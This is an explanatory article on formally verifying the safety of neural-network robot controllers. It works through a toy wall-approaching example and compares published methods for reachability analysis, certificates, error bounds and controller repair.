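Suppose a robot is $x$ metres from a wall and can set its speed directly. Its policy is a network with two ReLU units, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{0,z\}$:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The robot drives towards the wall at 1 m/s when it is more than a metre away. Within a metre, its speed $u$ in metres per second equals its distance $x$ from the wall in metres. It chooses a new speed every half second, so its next distance is $x'=x-0.5u$. A negative distance means a crash. The robot never crashes, because within the last metre each step halves the distance.

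A verifier can prove this for all starting distances from 0.8 to 1.2 m by using **interval bound propagation**, which calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each stage.

1. The first unit's output is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The second unit's output is between 0 and 0.2.
3. The speed is therefore between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.
4. The next distance is between 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

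These bounds are correct but loose, as the true next distance is between 0.4 and 0.7 m. The lower limit of 0.2 m comes from combining a starting distance of 0.8 m with a speed of 1.2 m/s, but the policy never chooses that speed at that distance. The calculation does not account for how the speed depends on the distance. The next step starts from the loose bounds and makes them looser.

| Step | True distance | Interval bounds | Bounds after splitting at 1 m |
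|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.175 | −0.65 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.6 |

The true range shrinks at every step, but the interval bounds widen and include a crash from step 2 onward, so the verifier can't prove that the policy is safe, although it is. Splitting the starting range in two and following each piece separately delays the false alarm by only one step.

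### Keeping track of how values depend on each other

Better verifiers use straight lines instead of fixed numbers as bounds. In the example, the second unit's output is at least 0 and at most $0.5x-0.4$ for any distance from 0.8 to 1.2. Substituting these lines into the policy and the motion gives

$$0.5x\ \le\ x'\ \le\ 0.75x-0.2 .$$

Evaluating this at the ends of the range gives a next distance between 0.4 and 0.7, and these bounds are exact. After that, the robot is always within a metre of the wall, so $x'=0.5x$ and the bounds stay exact.

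Larger networks rarely give such tight bounds, because each ReLU unit that could be on or off leaves a gap between its upper and lower bounding lines. A verifier can remove the gap by treating the two cases separately, since the unit is linear in each. But $k$ undecided units have up to $2^k$ combinations of cases. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and the 256 units of a network with two layers of 128 could give about $10^{77}$. In a proof over several steps, each combination at one step can branch again at the next, so 20 undecided units at each of 10 steps give up to $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$.

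**Branch-and-bound** avoids working through most of these cases. It calculates bounds for the whole problem and stops if they settle the question. Otherwise, it splits either the range of states or the cases for one unit, then repeats this on each part. One good bound can rule out millions of combinations at once, and a narrower range of states leaves fewer units undecided. In the worst case, the number of parts still grows exponentially. As Marzari and colleagues explain, the underlying problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every network.

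### How looseness grows in a real comparison

**Reachability analysis** repeats such calculations step by step to enclose all the states the system could reach. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured how loose the results become for a simulated rover with three state variables. The rover used a ReLU policy network with two layers of 128 units, and its position estimate could be off by up to half a metre in each direction.

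One paper compared its own method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV, a widely used tool that passes sets of states through the system. RoVer-CoRe divides the state space into a grid and solves an equation for the worst outcome from each grid point. Both methods calculated the set of states from which a collision was possible within a given time.

| Time covered | Volume, RoVer-CoRe | Volume, NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
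| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

When the analysis covered 2.5 seconds, NNV flagged a region of starting states with more than three times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's. NNV's region is still a valid warning, but an engineer who relied on it would reject many safe states. RoVer-CoRe also uses loose bounds on the network's output, so its region may be too large as well.

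RoVer-CoRe's grid had a million points for three state variables. At the same resolution, a grid for six would need $10^{12}$ points. The same growth limits dense sampling for barrier functions.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A verifier can also start from the unsafe states and work out which earlier states could lead to them. In the wall example, no distance of 0 or more leads to a crash in one step, so the loose forward bounds after one step, 0.2 to 0.9, are enough to prove that the second step is safe too.

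Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions in a method called FaBRIC, which calculates forwards for at least three quarters of the steps and backwards for the rest. The policy is safe if the forward sets contain no unsafe state and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set.

For each task, the table shows the range of times over three network sizes, the largest of which had four times as many neurons as the smallest. The forward times cover proving that the system avoids unsafe states and reaches its goal, whereas the FaBRIC times cover only proving that it avoids unsafe states.

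| Task | Steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart | 20 | 2 to 3 seconds | 6 to 9 seconds |
| Car, four state variables | 50 | 19 to 49 minutes | 4 to 7 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude, six state variables | 10 | 97 to 120 minutes | 58 to 70 minutes |

The aircraft task took the longest although it had the fewest steps, which suggests that the number and interaction of state variables mattered more than the horizon. Network size had a smaller effect. Forward analysis of the large network, which had twice as many neurons as the medium one, took 2.5 times as long for the car but only 1.2 times as long for the aircraft. Using FaBRIC to also prove that the aircraft reaches its target took up to twice as long in total as forward analysis alone.

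### Checking a learned certificate

Engineers can avoid following the system over many steps if they have a certificate, such as a barrier function $B$. They then need to prove three conditions:

- $B(x)\ge 0$ for every starting state
- $B(x)<0$ for every unsafe state
- if $B(x)\ge 0$, then $B(x')\ge 0$ for every possible next state $x'$

Together, these conditions prove safety for any number of steps, although each one covers at most one step. In the wall example, the distances from 0 to 1.2 m form a safe set. From any distance in this set, the robot moves to a distance between 0 and 0.7 m, which is also in the set.

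Even this small proof needs more than simple intervals. For distances from 0 to some small number $w$, interval bounds only show that the next distance is between $-w/2$ and $w$. This lower bound is negative for every positive $w$, so splitting the range more finely never completes the proof. A verifier that uses the relation $x'=0.5x$ completes it immediately.

Many filters learn their barrier functions from data, and a learned function may break these conditions. According to Manganaris and colleagues, this can happen because the network is unable to represent a valid certificate or because training on a finite sample doesn't enforce the conditions everywhere. Some methods therefore alternate between training and checking. A solver searches for a state that breaks a condition, the engineers add this **counterexample** to the training data, and the process repeats until the solver proves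 that none remains. The solver has to analyze the certificate as well as the policy, so the scaling problem remains.

Another kind of certificate proves contraction, which means that any two trajectories move closer together over time. A robot with this property converges on a planned path if the path is physically possible. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a policy and a contraction certificate together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They included the worst-case bound in the training objective, so the certificate is valid once that objective reaches zero.

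How the condition is written matters because bounds become looser when a variable appears several times in a formula. In an example with one state variable, the proof must show that a quantity is never positive. The standard formula bounds it between −5.75 and 1.5, which doesn't rule out positive values. An equivalent formula with fewer repetitions bounds it between −5 and 0, which completes the proof.

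They also reduce the number of cases to check. The condition for the quadrotor involves a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries each have a lower and an upper bound, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of extreme values. They need to check only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ of these because of a theorem about such matrices, but that number still doubles with each additional state variable. Training the networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, took 644 seconds.

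The certificate has practical limits. It measures the distance between two trajectories with a learned formula, and the bounds on that formula allow the ordinary distance to grow up to about sevenfold at first. At the proven convergence rate, the guaranteed upper bound on the distance falls below the starting distance only after about 20 seconds. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the quadrotor stays in the certified region or that its commands stay within physical limits. Some simulated runs left the region, although the policy brought them back.

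### Horizon and architecture

A suitable controller architecture can make verification over long horizons manageable. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one fixed action to each cell, so the verifier can look up the exact action instead of calculating bounds for a neural network. In a simulated spacecraft-docking task, they certified three such controllers over more than 850 steps, from every state in the chosen starting region until docking. This took between 15 and 65 minutes, including any repairs. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified all of a smaller starting region for the same task.

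Most policies from recent work on offline learning are harder to verify. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feed-forward networks made of linear pieces, and work on verifying transformers and diffusion models has only begun. Marzari and colleagues explain that a transformer's attention mechanism isn't made of linear pieces and that the transformer's input is a history of varying length. If a policy has an internal memory, the verifier may include memory contents that no real history could produce, and then report violations that can't happen.

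These published times don't show a general limit on what verification can handle, because the studies used different hardware, dynamics and properties. Marzari and colleagues also note that there are no standard benchmarks for proofs over several steps.

### How errors in the data weaken a proof

The model of motion often comes from recorded data, so a proof must allow for its errors. Suppose the wall example's formula for the next distance can be wrong by up to 5 cm. Starting at 0.8 m, the shortest possible distances after one, two, three and four steps are 0.35, 0.125, 0.0125 and −0.044 m. The proof now holds for three steps instead of forever. Reducing the error to 1 cm extends it only to five steps, because this policy drives right up to the wall.

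Engineers can measure a model's error only at states where they have data. To bound it elsewhere, they must assume a limit on how quickly the real system's behaviour can change from one state to another. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use this approach to prove that disturbances don't grow as they pass along a line of vehicles or drones. They sample the system on a regular grid and bound the model's error by

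$$\epsilon=\hat\epsilon+\tfrac12\,(L_f+L_{\hat f})\,\|\Delta\| .$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest error at any grid point, $\|\Delta\|$ is the diagonal of a grid cell, and $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the fitted model. Every state is within half a diagonal of a grid point, and the error can grow by at most the second term over that distance. The certificate must then satisfy its condition with a margin of at least $\epsilon$ times the certificate's Lipschitz constant.

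For example, suppose a system has two variables, the grid spacing is 0.1, both constants are 1 and the largest measured error is 0.01. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.141 = 0.151, and more than 90% of it comes from the gaps between samples. A model that fits the samples perfectly would lower the bound only to 0.141.

Recordings from a working machine don't form a regular grid. If part of a passage is half a metre from the nearest recorded state, the same constants allow an error of up to 0.01 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.01, which is far too large for a useful proof. Data also can't establish the real system's constant $L_f$. Zhou and colleagues assume that engineers know it from physics, but an unrecorded patch of ice could change the motion more abruptly than that value allows.

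The theorem applies only within a bounded operating region, so it doesn't cover a robot that starts outside that region or leaves it. Engineers therefore need to prove both that the robot stays inside the region and that its behaviour there is safe.

Verification also requires a bound on perception errors. In a second case study, Lin and colleagues verified a system that taxis an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. They took the range of estimation errors from test images made in a flight simulator. The proof succeeded for a range that contained 99.68% of the observed errors, so about one in 300 was too large for the proof to cover. If a 20-second run used 200 images with independent errors, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such error. The proof would not apply to that run, though the error might not cause an accident.

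The original controller failed the check with a range that covered 99.7% of the errors. Lin and colleagues then varied its two settings and found other values that passed.

### A guarantee for every state or for most samples

Test runs can bound the probability of a violation, while a formal proof rules out violations if its assumptions hold. For a rover controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random estimation errors. The simulations failed to identify many states from which the worst sequence of errors would cause a collision, even though the results had stabilised after a tenth of the runs.

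Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst case may need a long series of errors in the same direction. If a collision requires an error in the worst 10% of the range at ten steps in a row, independent random sensor noise will cause it about once in ten billion runs. But a misaligned camera can produce the same error at every step, so whether the worst case matters depends on the machine.

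Accepting some uncertainty makes verification much faster. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the inputs that lead a policy to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which finds only part of the unsafe region but includes no safe inputs, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Engineers could use such a map to decide where to collect more data.

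Testing and proof also rest on different assumptions. Test runs on the real machine include its actual brakes, floor and sensors, but the results apply only to conditions like those in the test. A proof needs no assumption about how often each situation occurs, but it depends on the model of the machine. A few test runs might reveal worn brakes that the model leaves out.

### Repairing a policy that fails verification

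If verification produces a real counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data with a safer action. The safer action may have to come several steps before the violation. Retraining on the corrected example can also change the policy in states that were already safe.

Kresse and colleagues developed a repair method, ReachECO, that changes only selected cells of a controller.

1. **Find the failure.** ReachECO calculates the reachable states forwards until some of them could lead to a violation at the next step.
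2. **Look for another action.** It searches for an action that avoids the violation. If none exists, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
3. **Combine the changes.** Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies every repair and stays close to the original controller.
4. **Verify again.** The changes affect which states the system reaches later, so ReachECO repeats the analysis from the earliest step affected.

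If ReachECO finds no repair, it reports the result as unknown. Searching all possible actions would find any repair that exists within the verifier's approximation, but the team limited the search to a few actions to save time.

In tests on adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower vehicle ahead, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers. The repaired controllers were proved never to cause a collision under the model, for any length of time. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares ReachECO with other methods, some of which need to know the "losing states" (those from which a collision is unavoidable) in advance.

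| Method | Losing states given | Certified | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Local patch, ReLU network | Yes | Verifier couldn't check it | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
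| Fine-tuning with a safety-based reward, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

Both methods that fine-tuned on counterexamples eventually produced a certified controller, but they changed about half or nearly all of its behaviour, even though the training data included safe examples from the original controller to limit such changes. Fine-tuning with a safety-based reward sharply reduced the task reward in some runs and never produced a controller that was safe in every test. The ReLU networks started out safer than the other controllers, which partly explains why the local patch changed so little.

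Knowing the losing states made verification and repair much faster. In a version of the task with a smaller starting region, they took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO didn't track losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set.

In the docking task, one controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells although it had passed every test run. The third was safe in only 75.9% of test runs from the starting region. Repairing it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and slightly increased its reward.

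In a third task, a simulated car completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, which implies a violation rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Verification still found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the test runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the verifier's bounds were too loose.

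All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to larger systems the most important remaining challenge. Their guarantee also covers only the chosen starting states and unsafe set. A trajectory that starts elsewhere can pass through a changed cell and reach states that nobody has checked. The model can also omit dangers. For example, the cruise-control model includes only the vehicle ahead, so a repair that makes the car brake harder could increase the risk of a collision from behind without invalidating the proof.
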